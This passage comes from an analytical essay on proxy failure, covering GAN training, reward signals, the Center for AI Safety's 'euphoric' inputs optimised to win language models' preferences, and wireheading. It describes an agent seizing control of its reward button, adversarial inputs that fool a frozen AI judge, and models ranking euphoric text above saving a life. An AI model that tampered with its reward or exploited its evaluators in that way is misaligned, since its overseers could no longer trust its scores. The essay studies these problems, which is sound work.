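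A later result makes stopping look more important for very capable agents. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about the designer's preferences a proxy that scores outcomes must contain to be safe. Their proxy can take every feature of the outcome into account, so it may fail even when it leaves nothing out. The number of bits in the designer's message to the agent limits how much information the proxy can contain, whether the message consists of rules or people's ratings.

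Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two agents. One knows nothing about the world or the designer's preferences, like an untrained robot that falls over and stays there. The other is extremely capable and maximises a goal unrelated to the designer's, which may lead it to change the world beyond recognition. In the settings they have in mind, the capable agent does far more harm, and an outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the values the two agents achieve. Suppose an electricity company has a coding agent for the software that runs its grid. If the agent does nothing, the company still has the grid it had before, and an agent that acted at random would struggle even to get a code change accepted.

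They prove that, under certain conditions, almost any fixed objective of this kind leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable outcomes. Like Actual Balance, the argument depends on the present state being much better than the states that a capable agent with the wrong goal tends to bring about. That is plausible for an electricity grid and more plausible for a planet with people on it, but mathematics alone cannot establish it.

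### Brains, institutions and evolution

In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue that a single mechanism causes proxy failure in many kinds of systems. They use the term more broadly than Neth does, to cover any divergence between a proxy and a goal, so the value may not have fallen in every case they discuss.

Their opening example comes from Hanoi in 1902, where French officials worried about plague paid for dead rats and later for rats' tails. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but people soon noticed live rats without tails, and some residents were breeding rats for the reward. When the officials ended the scheme, the breeders released their worthless rats and the population surged. The officials had wanted fewer rats, so by their own standard this was proxy failure in the strict sense.

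John and colleagues call the officials the regulator and the residents the agents, but neither has to be a person. The regulator is whatever part of a system rewards or selects agents according to a proxy. John and colleagues argue that there is pressure for the proxy to diverge from the goal when agents gain or lose by their performance on the proxy and the system is complex enough to contain ways of raising the proxy that serve the goal less well than others. They expect more complex systems to contain more such ways, but describe this as a hypothesis that still needs rigorous testing.

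In the brain, the proxy is dopamine signalling, which helps determine how much the brain values an action. Addictive drugs raise the signal directly, so the brain overvalues taking them and the person neglects other activities. In a firm, the proxy might be a performance target that employees can meet in ways that harm the firm. In evolution, it might be a peacock's tail, which a peahen uses to judge the quality of her future offspring, and a male may benefit from a display that exaggerates his quality.

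Maximising a proxy doesn't always lower the value it stands for. Some signals in nature are hard to fake because the quality they indicate produces them. Others become inflated but remain informative, much as the best pupils can still get the best marks after everyone's marks have risen. John and colleagues expect the proxy and the value to diverge less where selection also acts on the regulators. A peahen that chooses badly leaves fewer descendants, and a firm with foolish targets may go bankrupt, but a government department can keep a bad target for decades.

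The goal is much clearer in some of these cases than in others. The officials in Hanoi could state theirs. For the brain, John and colleagues allow the goal to be fitness, usefulness to the person or well-being, and say their account works for any of them. These goals can conflict, as they do when someone uses contraception, so the same brain might be failing at one and succeeding at another.

In *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making*, a commentary published with the article, Pier Luigi Sacco (2024) accepts the general framework but thinks that much of the trouble comes from economists' idea of a goal. They assume that people maximise utility, which in his view confuses pleasure with the organism's actual goals of survival and health. He also argues that the brain continually rebalances many needs rather than optimising any single quantity. If he is right,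 this counts against John and colleagues' claim that a system must rank its options on a single scale to choose consistently.

Sacco's objection to the single scale is good, but his replacement for utility also has a problem. A mountaineer may knowingly risk her life for a summit, so even if her body is organised around survival, it doesn't follow that she values survival most.

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy make a more radical objection, which John and colleagues discuss in a box. They argued in 1988 that an addict who takes drugs must prefer taking them. This applies the target view to addiction and rules out proxy failure in the brain by definition. John and colleagues reply, in effect, that we shouldn't equate what people choose with what is good by their own standards. The example of the man who deleted his game supports this reply, but John and colleagues' evidence about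 dopamine could not persuade someone who accepts Becker and Murphy's definition.

### What if there are no true values?

All these models start with a true utility function, reward or goal, so they assume the first condition for betrayal, that there is a value distinct from the proxy. They are used to investigate the second, that the two diverge when an agent maximises the proxy. Charlie Steiner, who has written a series of posts about Goodhart's law and AI, doubts the assumption. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, he proposes a picture in which people have no True Values, and we can only compare one set of inferred values with another.

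The doubt arises because nobody can observe a person's values directly. An observer has to infer them from what the person does and says, and decide how much of that to treat as error. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, a post on the same problem, shows that if the observer doesn't assume people are rational, their behaviour is compatible with any values. A man who always orders coffee may prefer coffee, or he may prefer tea and consistently fail to order it. The post also points out that in practice we say a great deal about what people want and where they go wrong, so we must be relying on further assumptions. Steiner argues that different reasonable assumptions can yield different values, and nothing guarantees that one set of values is the real one.

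On Steiner's view, the arguments about Goodhart's law still apply, but they explain how several sets of inferred values diverge from one another, rather than how a proxy diverges from someone's true values. The two versions look alike in easy cases such as Hanoi, where every interpretation of the officials' values implies that they did not want more rats.

Neth doesn't discuss Steiner, but his conditions answer part of the objection. Compactness needs a utility function with a meaningful scale. Actual Balance needs only an ordering of states from worse to better, because changing the utility numbers doesn't affect it as long as the order stays the same. Some pairs of states may even be impossible to rank. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best.

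People can therefore object to what the agent has done without first agreeing on a single true utility function. Suppose they agree that happiness and beauty both matter in Neth's example, but not on how much. Going from (3, 3) to (4.25, 0) is a loss for someone who counts them equally. It is also a loss for someone who thinks a unit of happiness is worth two units of beauty, whose total falls from 9 to about 8.5. The same is true for everyone who values a unit of happiness at less than about 2.4 units of beauty.

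But someone who values happiness three times as much as beauty will disagree. By her ordering, the total rises from 12 to about 12.7, so the agent has improved things. Her own best state would still contain a fair amount of beauty, so Minimal Balance holds for her, but Actual Balance does not. Each person can calculate whether the agent has made things worse by their own ordering, but the calculation doesn't determine whose ordering should count.

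The dispute over the generator in Tyre's puzzle is entirely about how to order the pictures. A discriminator that no longer detects bad pictures is an incomplete proxy if we use the engineer's ordering, but a complete one if we order pictures by whether they pass. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell avoid this problem by stipulating that their robot has no inherent connection to the human's utility function, so any loss in their model is a loss to the human.

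People, unlike the generator, have views about how we should interpret them, and those views give us more evidence for choosing an interpretation. Steiner thinks one way for an AI to go wrong is to model humans in a way that conflicts with their meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences or about how others should interpret them. He admits that this is self-referential, since an observer has to infer meta-preferences too, but he finds that acceptable. The man who stayed up playing his game would reject any claim that those five nights revealed what he cared about most. This doesn't prove that he has one true ordering, but his objection is still a reason for us to prefer some orderings to others.

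## What happens when an optimiser can fool the mechanism that judges it?

Unlike the agent in Neth's examples, which maximises a fixed proxy, the generator in a GAN is trained against a discriminator that keeps learning, so a trick that fools it now may fail a few rounds later. This is why GANs can produce good pictures, and why they go wrong when the discriminator falls behind.

### How the two networks train each other

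Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compare the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The generator turns a list of random numbers, z, into a picture, G(z). The discriminator takes a picture, x, and outputs a number between 0 and 1, D(x), which is its estimate of the probability that x is real. Both networks train on the same quantity:

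V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E means the average over real pictures in the first term and over generated pictures in the second. The first term is high when the discriminator gives real pictures numbers near 1, and the second is high when it gives generated pictures numbers near 0. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. The generator can change only the second term, which contains no real pictures, so real pictures can influence it only through the discriminator.

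The training algorithm alternates between the discriminator and the generator. It draws a batch of real pictures and a batch of generated ones, then changes the discriminator's parameters slightly in the direction that raises V. After one or more of these steps, it draws new random numbers and changes the generator's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers V. Goodfellow and colleagues used one discriminator step for each generator step, the option that required the least computing. Training the discriminator to its optimum every time would take too much computing and, with a limited collection of pictures, would lead to overfitting, in which a network learns the peculiarities of its training examples.

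We can still work out what the best discriminator would be. Take one kind of picture, and call its share of the real pictures p_data and its share of the generated pictures p_gen. It contributes p_data log D + p_gen log(1 − D) to V. A small increase in D raises the first part at a rate of p_data/D and lowers the second at a rate of p_gen/(1 − D). The best D is the one at which these rates are equal:

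D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x))

Suppose half of the real pictures are of kind A and half are of kind B, but 80% of the generator's pictures are of kind A. Among 100 real and 100 generated pictures, 50 of the 130 As are real, so the best D(A) is 50/130, or about 0.38. Of the 70 Bs, 50 are real, so the best D(B) is about 0.71. The generator can lower V by making more Bs. If it moves to 70% A and the discriminator adjusts, D(A) becomes 0.42 and D(B) becomes 0.63. At 60% A they are 0.45 and 0.56. At 50% both are 0.5, and the generator can no longer lower V by changing its mix.

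Goodfellow and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the discriminator is always the best possible one, V equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions of real and generated pictures. The divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and it is zero only when they are identical. The lowest V the generator can reach is therefore −log 4, about −1.39, which requires matching the data distribution exactly. D is then 1/2 everywhere, meaning the discriminator gives every picture an even chance of being real.

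The proof that training reaches this point assumes that both networks have enough capacity, that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and that the generator changes by small amounts. It also assumes that training can adjust the output for each picture directly, or "in function space", as the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) puts it. Real training adjusts parameters that affect many pictures at once. According to *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of optimisation methods, GAN training can in practice cycle or collapse onto a few kinds of picture, and the discriminator's score may be a poor guide to how good the pictures look.

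### Freezing the discriminator

Suppose an engineer stops training the discriminator while the generator is still making 80% As. D(A) stays at 0.38 and D(B) at 0.71 whatever the generator does next, so the generator scores highest by making only Bs. Its share of As then goes from 30 percentage points too high to 50 points too low.

The table gives V for three generators, first with the frozen discriminator and then with one that has fully adjusted to the generator's new output. A lower V is better for the generator.

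| Generator's output | V, frozen discriminator | V, adjusted discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| 80% A, 20% B | −1.28 | −1.28 |
| 50% A, 50% B | −1.52 | −1.39 |
| 100% B | −1.90 | −0.95 |

A generator that makes only Bs scores better against the frozen discriminator than one that imitates the data perfectly. Its score also beats −1.39, the best any generator can get when the discriminator is adjusted to that generator. The Bs-only generator gets the worst score in the table once the discriminator is adjusted.

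*Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) shows that, in general, if the discriminator is fixed and the generator can produce any mix of pictures, the generator does best by producing only those with the highest D. The same analysis shows that a discriminator that has to be fixed before such a generator is optimised should not distinguish between pictures at all and should give each one 1/2, because any preference would give the generator something to exploit. This keeps V at −1.39 whatever the generator makes, whereas the frozen discriminator in our example let V fall to −1.90. The analysis describes a worst case, because real generators can't make every possible picture.

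So far the generator has only chosen between A and B, which the discriminator has been trained on. Now suppose there is a third kind of picture, C, which occurs neither in the data nor in anything the generator has made. The formula for the best discriminator gives 0/0 for C. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that D does not need to be defined there, and the proof still holds. But an actual network outputs a number for any picture. For C, that number depends on how the network generalises from As and Bs, and it might be 0.95. If the generator then finds C, it can lower V to about −3.64 by making only C. This is a small example of extremal Goodhart, and C affects the discriminator in roughly the way the striped rod affects a gull chick.

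A discriminator that resumes learning will correct the mistake. No real picture is a C, so the optimal D(C) falls to 0 as soon as the generator makes any. But the discriminator gets no examples of C until the generator starts producing them, so it corrects the error only after the generator has exploited it. It may also overrate other kinds of fake picture, and the same delay would apply to those.

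The convergence proof also needs the generator to move in small steps. Suppose the generator makes only Bs and the discriminator adjusts fully, so D(A) rises to 1 and D(B) falls to 0.33. If the generator then jumps to its best reply, it makes only As. The discriminator adjusts again, the two values swap, and the generator jumps back. The two networks can repeat this forever without settling on an even mix, even though the discriminator is up to date after every jump.

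Goodfellow and colleagues warned that training the generator too much without updating the discriminator can lead to "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator turns many different random numbers into the same picture. The opposite problem can occur early in training, when the generated pictures are so bad that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty and the generator gets very little information about how to improve. To fix this, they proposed training the generator to raise log D(G(z)) instead of lowering log(1 − D(G(z))), where D(G(z)) is the probability the discriminator assigns to a generated picture being real. Both objectives lead to the same equilibrium, but when D(G(z)) is 0.01, a tiny increase in it changes the first quantity about a hundred times as much as the second.

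Good pictures therefore depend on both networks adjusting to each other at a suitable pace, since neither objective rewards good pictures on its own. The generator's objective rewards a high D, which a blank image would achieve if the discriminator accepted it, and the discriminator's objective rewards telling two sets of pictures apart. The mathematics yields a measure of resemblance to the data only if we assume that the discriminator is optimal for the current generator. Defenders of the joint view can use this to argue that the pair holds the value. But their account should also include the real photographs, because even perfectly matched networks would learn nothing about faces without pictures of faces.

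Goodfellow has compared the generator to both an artist and a counterfeiter, and the choice of metaphor also affects how the frozen case looks, though the mathematics is the same. An artist may feel that her work has lost its point if the critic will praise anything, but a counterfeiter has no such regret when shops accept blank paper, because he never cared about banknotes for their own sake.

### Optimising a picture against a fixed model

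A trained language model can also serve as a frozen discriminator. In *AI Wellbeing* (2026), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Richard Ren and colleagues looked for inputs that such models would prefer to almost anything else. They were studying what they call functional wellbeing, which a model has if it behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others bad, whether or not it is conscious.

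The researchers began by measuring preferences among ordinary conversations, using a procedure that Williams (2026) explains in *Do bots feel bad?*. They gave a model the transcripts of two conversations, laid out as if it had taken part in both, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". The model could answer only "A" or "B". From many answers, they estimated a utility for each conversation, with a mean and a standard deviation to allow for inconsistent choices. In the usual version of this statistical model, a conversation with a mean of 2 should be chosen over one with a mean of 1 about 76% of the time if both have a standard deviation of 1.

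The researchers also asked models to rate single experiences from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, these ratings correlated moderately with the utilities estimated from the choices (0.47 on average), and the correlation was higher in more capable models.

Next they reversed the procedure and looked for inputs that would score as high as possible, which they called euphorics. In *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026), Ren says they optimised only for the model's choice between A and B. For pictures, they started with random noise, worked out how a slight change to each pixel would affect the model's preference, changed the pixels accordingly and repeated the process. Each picture had 65,536 pixels to adjust (256 by 256).

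*AI "Euphorics" Experiments* (2026), an unsigned walk-through of the study, gives figures for the model Qwen 2.5 VL 72B. The picture's score started at about −2, passed that of the best natural image after about 75 steps and levelled off near 4.5 in a 500-step run. In a ranking of images and 644 written descriptions, the euphoric images came above 97% to 100% of the descriptions, including news that someone had cured cancer.

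The finished pictures still look like noise to people, but according to the Center for AI Safety, the models' descriptions of them included kittens, baby pandas, a smiling woman holding a laughing baby, and a Buddha in a garden with deer and butterflies. The pictures closely resemble input C because the search could go far outside the photographs and drawings that people normally use to train such models, and it found something the judge scored above all of them.

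The pictures also affected measures that the search had not used. According to the walk-through, the average self-rating rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, and the model's free writing became more positive by 0.48 on the study's sentiment measure. The Center for AI Safety takes this as evidence that the measures reflect one underlying property. That is a reasonable inference, but the property need not be wellbeing. A model that reports kittens and laughing babies has cheerful things to write about, and might give high ratings for the same reason.

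In another experiment, a model repeatedly chose among four options without knowing what they were. One led to euphoric images, one to pleasant natural images, one to unpleasant natural images and one to dysphoric images, which the researchers had optimised for the lowest possible score. After trying each option once, the model was free to choose. According to the walk-through, three models picked the euphoric option 61%, 78% and 82% of the time over 100 rounds, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. The images caused no meaningful drop in performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, so they did not work by confusing the models in general.

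In the walk-through, a picture optimised for one model also had little or no effect on another. By contrast, pictures designed to make image classifiers give the wrong label often work on several classifiers. The failure to transfer suggests that the search exploited quirks of one judge rather than finding a picture that is good by some wider standard. Showing the picture to a second judge could therefore serve as a check, but it would be much weaker if the search could optimise against both judges at once.

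Developers could presumably also retrain the model on the noisy pictures with correct descriptions, much as a GAN's discriminator learns to reject C. These pictures should then stop fooling the model, but a new search might find others that do.

A very effective euphoric could distort a model's other judgements. The centre's AI Wellbeing Index measures the share of a fixed set of conversations that a model does not rate as clearly negative. According to the walk-through, euphoric images raised this share from 79.3% to 96.3%. If the conversations were as unpleasant as before, the model may just have judged them more leniently. *desiderata for functional welfare experiments on llms*, a LessWrong post, argues that attempts to improve a model's functional welfare should preserve its ability to register whether it is succeeding or failing. Euphoric images could impair that ability by making nearly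 everything seem fine to the model.

### Preferring an afternoon to a cure

The researchers also used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, to produce written euphorics. One, for a text-only relative of the Qwen model, describes sunlight through leaves, children laughing nearby, the smell of fresh bread, a loved one's hand and a warm cup of tea. The Center for AI Safety's *New Research on AI Wellbeing* reports that models preferred inputs about cosy afternoons to curing cancer. In some contrived comparisons, they chose a euphoric text over saving a human life.

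This result differs from the noisy pictures, although a search produced both and models ranked both above things that matter far more to people. The text does describe a pleasant afternoon, so a model can rank it that highly without misreading it, whereas a model that reports kittens in a picture of coloured noise is wrong about the picture.

If the model prefers the noise because it mistakes it for a picture of kittens, it has made an error by the standard it applies to other pictures, since it can usually tell whether a photograph contains a kitten. Unlike a jewel beetle that mistakes a bottle for a mate, the language model can describe what it takes the image to show, but its description may not explain why it prefers the image. The search that produced the image might have raised the preference directly, and the description of kittens might be a side effect.

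One way to test whether the model prefers the picture because of the kittens would be to tell it truthfully that the picture is noise and contains no animals. A preference that depended on the kittens should fall once the model accepted the correction, so if it stayed just as high, the kittens were probably not the reason.

Mistaking the noise for a photograph of kittens cannot explain the model's whole preference for it. A model that made only that mistake should like the noise about as much as a real photograph of kittens, but the noise scored well above the best natural image. The comparison with a super-stimulus is therefore a good one, since the gull chicks also did more than mistake the rod for a parent.

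The written euphoric is harder to classify. The model may have a real but odd preference for pleasant afternoons, or it may have taken the question to be about its own enjoyment rather than what ought to happen. Many people have probably enjoyed an afternoon with friends more than any news of a medical breakthrough, but most of them would still choose the cure. Or the search may have found wording that tips the choice for reasons unrelated to its meaning, which would make the text much more like the noise.

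Paraphrasing the text could help distinguish these possibilities. If a version that keeps the meaning but changes the words scores just as high, the model seems to be responding to what the text describes. If the score drops sharply, the search has probably found a quirk in how the model responds to the original wording.

The text is arguably a super-stimulus even if the model understands it perfectly, because it combines more pleasant details than an ordinary afternoon contains, much as the rod combined several attractive features. But we don't know what the model's response was for. We can compare the rod with a parent's beak, while nobody has identified a corresponding natural object for a language model's choice between A and B. Without one, "super-stimulus" may just mean whatever the model likes most, a definition that would also include every favourite song.

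The two cases also differ in who could complain. Developers who want a model to care more about curing cancer than about tea can complain about its preference for the text, but the model may have no complaint, since it knowingly chose what it preferred. With the noise, the model itself might complain, if it really was after kittens. The target view fits the preference for the text well. We can also use it to describe the preference for the noise, by saying that the model was only ever after certain patterns of pixels, but then we have to treat the model's own description of the picture as irrelevant.

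### Does a high score show a good feeling?

Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, did his work partly on a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, but he is sceptical of the Center's stronger language about pleasure and pain. He examines the wellbeing study and two others to see if language models have functional valence, meaning states that play the same role as pleasant and unpleasant feelings, whether or not anyone consciously experiences them. He concludes that the evidence so far doesn't establish that they do.

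Williams accepts that researchers have found internal states that distinguish good from bad, vary by degree and respond fairly systematically to what a model reads. In the wellbeing study, researchers could predict a model's choices from its internal activity almost as well as from the utilities they had fitted to those choices (82.9% accuracy against 84.6%). But other kinds of state could have all these features.

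They might be preferences, which rank options without any of them being pleasant. They might be value judgements, since a person can judge that ten thousand deaths are worse than a thousand without feeling anything at the time. Or the model might be playing a role. Asking which experience made it happier presupposes that it can be happy, which may lead it to portray someone who can. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, similarly says in Gioino's article that it is unclear whether a model is expressing actual feelings or representing what a helpful assistant would feel.

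The wellbeing study did test behaviour, by giving models a function they could call to end a conversation. They used it more in conversations with low estimated utility. Williams thinks this comes closer to testing for valence than anything in the other two studies. But the relationship was much stronger in some models than in others, and training could explain it instead. A model may learn in training which topics are inappropriate, and that judgement could lead it both to end a conversation and to say that the conversation made it sad.

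Williams proposes a more direct test, modelled on painkillers, which people take to change how they feel even when the injury stays the same. A model would choose among buttons that raise, lower or leave alone the internal activity that researchers suspect encodes valence. If the activity works like a feeling, the model should return to the button that raises it, especially when it starts from a low state. The options in the similar four-option experiment delivered pictures and did not act directly on the model's internal states, which is why Williams says euphorics are "more like superstimuli" than drugs.

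*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) takes a more favourable view, arguing that functional welfare already exists in AI systems and that good experiments on it are possible. It proposes three tests for attributing a functional welfare state to a system. Several measures should agree, the state should predict behaviour outside the setting that produced it, and a model fine-tuned to change its welfare should still differ from the original when both receive the same conversation history.

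The measures agree fairly well on the euphoric images, and the images' effect on the repeated choices is some evidence of prediction in a new setting. The fine-tuning test doesn't apply, because the researchers changed the picture, not the model. These results count against the idea that each measure picks up its own random noise. They are much weaker evidence against role-play, because an actor playing a happy man would also report a good mood, talk cheerfully and keep choosing pleasant things. Williams suggests changing the character a model portrays and checking whether the supposed feelings change too. He would count such a change as evidence for role-play, though he notes that some philosophers would attribute real mental states to the character.

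His critique is weaker against calling the images super-stimuli, because the researchers can count a model's choices just as Tinbergen could count a chick's pecks without knowing whether pecking felt good. The critique matters more to the question of whether anything good or bad has happened to the model. If the model has only preferences, a misleading picture could still make it choose something it would otherwise reject, but nobody could infer that it had enjoyed the picture or would suffer without it.

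These experiments also differ from Tyre's puzzle in that they separate the judge from the optimiser. The language model that reports kittens is in the discriminator's position, as the judge being fooled, and the search that produced the picture is in the generator's. In a GAN, too, the discriminator responds too strongly to C, while the generator merely supplies it, as a drinks company supplies sugar. So when a super-stimulus fools the discriminator, this does not show that the generator has lost anything. The puzzle is harder in the case of a person who seeks out sweet drinks, because the same person does the seeking and the responding.

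## Is a reward signal the value itself or evidence about it?

When someone has a sweet drink, a signal in her brain reinforces the drinking. If that signal is what she values, a drink sweeter than any fruit gives her more of it, but if the signal is only evidence about what she values, it may be misleading. Paul de Font-Reaulx defends the second view, which he calls evidentialism, in *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026).

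### One number with two jobs

In reinforcement learning, an ideal agent chooses its actions to maximise the total reward it can expect, usually giving less weight to later reward. Many actions bring reward only later, so the agent also keeps a value function, an estimate of the reward likely to follow from each situation. Brain activity in animals resembles some reinforcement learning algorithms closely enough that researchers use the algorithms to model motivation. De Font-Reaulx asks what, if anything, serves as reward in people.

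He identifies two demands on reward. It has to teach, so it should be simple enough for an innate signal to supply. It is also what an ideal agent ultimately tries to get, so a person should be able to recognise it as the point of what she does. The taste of sugar meets the first demand and her children's well-being meets the second, but it is hard to think of anything that meets both.

Computer scientists usually treat a reward signal as both the value itself and evidence about it. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, examine the claim that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a signal the agent receives, and they try to specify exactly what goals must be like for it to hold. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the same claim among three assumptions that the field should make explicit and reconsider. An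 engineer can often stipulate that the signal is both, because she decides what her chess program is for, but nobody has made that decision for people.

### Innate signals and acquired goals

Nativists identify reward with the innate signals that high-calorie food, sex and bodily harm trigger. Other things, such as a banknote or a sound that predicts cheese, become attractive because they lead to these signals. This view fits the learning algorithms well, but de Font-Reaulx raises two objections. First, if all motivation aims at innate reward, people pursue science and love only to get more of these signals. Critics often make the same complaint about the theory that people only ever want pleasure. Second, if the signal is the goal, the best possible life consists of pressing a button that produces it. Yet people regard compulsive doomscrolling as a problem and can resist it when they reflect.

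A nativist can explain why someone stops scrolling, since that person may expect more reward from a good night's sleep. This explanation doesn't help with a button that gives more reward than any alternative. The nativist then has to say that pressing the button would serve the person's goals perfectly.

On the goal-based view, reward is the achievement of a terminal goal, something a person has come to want for its own sake, such as proving the Goldbach conjecture (a famous problem about prime numbers) or seeing her children flourish. De Font-Reaulx objects that people presumably acquire such goals by learning, and learning needs a target. If terminal goals are the target, learning each new one seems to require an earlier one. A defender could stop the regress by saying that people pick up some goals just by growing older or copying their parents, but it would then be harder to explain why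 some new goals feel like discoveries and others like mistakes.

His other objection is that sophisticated goals and simple reinforcers play very different roles. A mathematician who is rewarded for proving a conjecture may work on it for thirty years without once receiving the reward, so she can't use it to learn whether Tuesday's approach was any good. It is also unclear what would trigger the reward. If believing she has a proof is enough, a convincing false proof would also trigger it, and the problem of wireheading returns. If the proof has to be correct, her brain may be unable to detect the reward.

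In the philosophers Tim Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly's theory, the reward signal is neither the value itself nor evidence about it. Pober (2024) sets out and then amends their theory in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*. On their theory, to want something for its own sake is to have a reward system that treats it as a reward, meaning that it triggers a particular kind of learning. The person wants the thing, whether it is juice or her dancing partner's approval, and not the learning signal. If she produced the signal with a button, she wouldn't be getting the juice she wanted. But as Pober explains, on their account the signal can't misrepresent how much reward she is getting, because it constitutes that amount.

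Pober tests the theory on two examples. Marge has never eaten frogs' legs and expects to hate them, but loves them when she tries them. Homer buys a chocolate bar he adored as a child. His mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. On the original theory, Marge wanted frogs' legs all along, or at least something that tastes like them, and Homer did not want the bar. Pober finds this implausible and proposes that wanting something means one's reward system expects it to be rewarding.

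The choice matters for addiction. On Pober's reading of the neuroscience, an addict's reward system consistently overpredicts how much reward the drug will bring. Schroeder and Arpaly see this faulty prediction as separate from the addict's desires and think it may reduce his responsibility, whereas Pober thinks the prediction is itself the desire.

An evidentialist can accept much of this. Marge and Homer each started with an estimate, took a mouthful, and revised the estimate on that evidence. But she can also ask whether the evidence was misleading, a question that makes no sense if received reward is the final standard.

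### Two ways to learn from a signal

Temporal-difference learning is a standard method for updating a value function. When an agent moves from one situation to the next, it compares what it expected with what it found:

error = r + V(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward signal it has just received, and each V is its current estimate of the reward still to come. It then adds the error, or a fraction of it, to V(now). In de Font-Reaulx's example, a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese, which produces a signal of 1. Suppose that nothing of interest follows the cheese, so V(next) is 0, and that the mouse corrects half of the error each time:

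| Trial | V(sound) before | Error | V(sound) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

V(sound) approaches 1, and the cheese eventually produces no error because the mouse fully expects it. Pober describes an experiment in which Wolfram Schultz and colleagues saw something similar in monkeys. A light signaled that pressing a lever would bring apple juice. Early on, activity in the monkeys' dopamine system rose when they received the juice. Once they had learned the task, it rose when the light came on. In the formula, the error is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 when a light that has come to predict the juice appears unexpectedly, and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 when the juice follows.

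Suppose a click comes before a pulse through a wire, which produces a signal of 1 in the mouse's brain without any cheese. The update doesn't depend on where r came from, so V(click) goes to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, just as V(sound) did. If the wire produces a signal of 5, V(click) approaches 5, and a mouse that follows its estimates will prefer the click.

Even so, the mouse may not go looking for the wire. An agent of this kind plans using its learned estimates, and before it has encountered the wire, these may give it no reason to approach. *Reward Function Design*, a post on choosing rewards for AI, says that training tends to bring the value function close to the true reward, but that the two diverge in unfamiliar situations. The agent may therefore ignore a wire that would give it a large reward, or be drawn to something that would give it none.

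A Bayesian agent can treat the same signal as evidence. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.5 probability that a state is valuable, and that a signal occurs with probability 0.9 if the state is valuable and 0.1 if it isn't. When the signal occurs, its belief that the state is valuable rises to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

But suppose it knows that a wire fires the signal regardless. The signal is then certain either way, so its belief becomes

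(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5,

which is where it started. De Font-Reaulx compares a manufactured signal to an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know its source. He concludes that a rational evidentialist agent would not wirehead, because it would be deliberately producing misleading evidence about its own target.

The agent has to at least suspect that the wire exists. If it assigns a 50% chance to a wire that fires whether or not the state is valuable, the signal raises its belief that the state is valuable to only about 63%, and its belief in the wire to 67%. If it has no idea that the wire exists, its belief that the state is valuable rises to 90%, and ten independent signals would bring the odds of that to about 3.5 billion to one, leaving it as wrong as the mouse and far more confident.

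It has an advantage over the mouse when somebody shows it the wire. If it remembers the evidence behind its belief, it can recalculate and return to 0.5 at once. The mouse has kept only a number, so even if it could understand what the wire does, the formula gives it no way to use that knowledge. V(click) can fall only trial by trial, as the mouse hears the click without the pulse.

De Font-Reaulx compares valuing to perceiving throughout the account. Light from an object produces a signal on the retina, from which the brain estimates distance, and the estimate is about the distance rather than the retina. In the same way, food produces a reward signal, from which the brain estimates value. In *Do Desires Provide Reasons?*, Archer argues against a similar comparison, on which a desire gives us reasons to act much as a perception gives us reasons to believe. Evidentialism could survive this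 argument because it gives the role of perception to the reward signal rather than to desire. But the analogy has another weak point, because we can check an estimate of distance with a tape measure, and it's not obvious how we would check an estimate of value.

### Separating the signal from the target

AI researchers have drawn much the same distinction when designing agents. *Embedded Agency* describes a set-up in which programmers press a button whenever the agent does something they like. If the agent aims for a high output from the button, it has a reason to seize control of it, even if the button is inside a protected box. The programmers could instead have the agent use the box to score the expected outcomes of its plans before acting. The box would then presumably give a low score to a plan to tamper with the box. Daniel Dewey called this second kind of agent an observation-utility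 maximiser.

*Embedded Agency* also explains a proposal by Tom Everitt and colleagues for agents whose reward signals are sometimes corrupt. In standard reinforcement learning, the feedback about a state comes from that state, so a corrupt state can produce a falsely high reward, like a restaurant that writes all its own reviews. In decoupled reinforcement learning, which they propose, feedback about a state can come from other states. The agent may then learn the correct values even though some of the feedback is wrong.

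Neither design protects the target from interference. Suppose an agent tries to satisfy people's preferences and discovers a drug that makes people want only more of the drug. It could easily satisfy them by handing out the drug. The agent would not be misreading any evidence, because people who had taken the drug really would want more of it. De Font-Reaulx avoids this problem by assuming that basic value, his name for what the mind ultimately optimises, never changes. That is a substantial assumption about human beings, since puberty or religious conversion may change what they basically value.

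### How people might learn what they value

John Wentworth and David Lorell reach a similar view from a different starting point in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*. People often say things like "I thought I wanted X", which suggests that they have beliefs about their values and can discover that those beliefs are wrong. But it is unclear what could count as evidence about values, since facts about the world don't seem to settle what anyone should value. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that reward provides this evidence.

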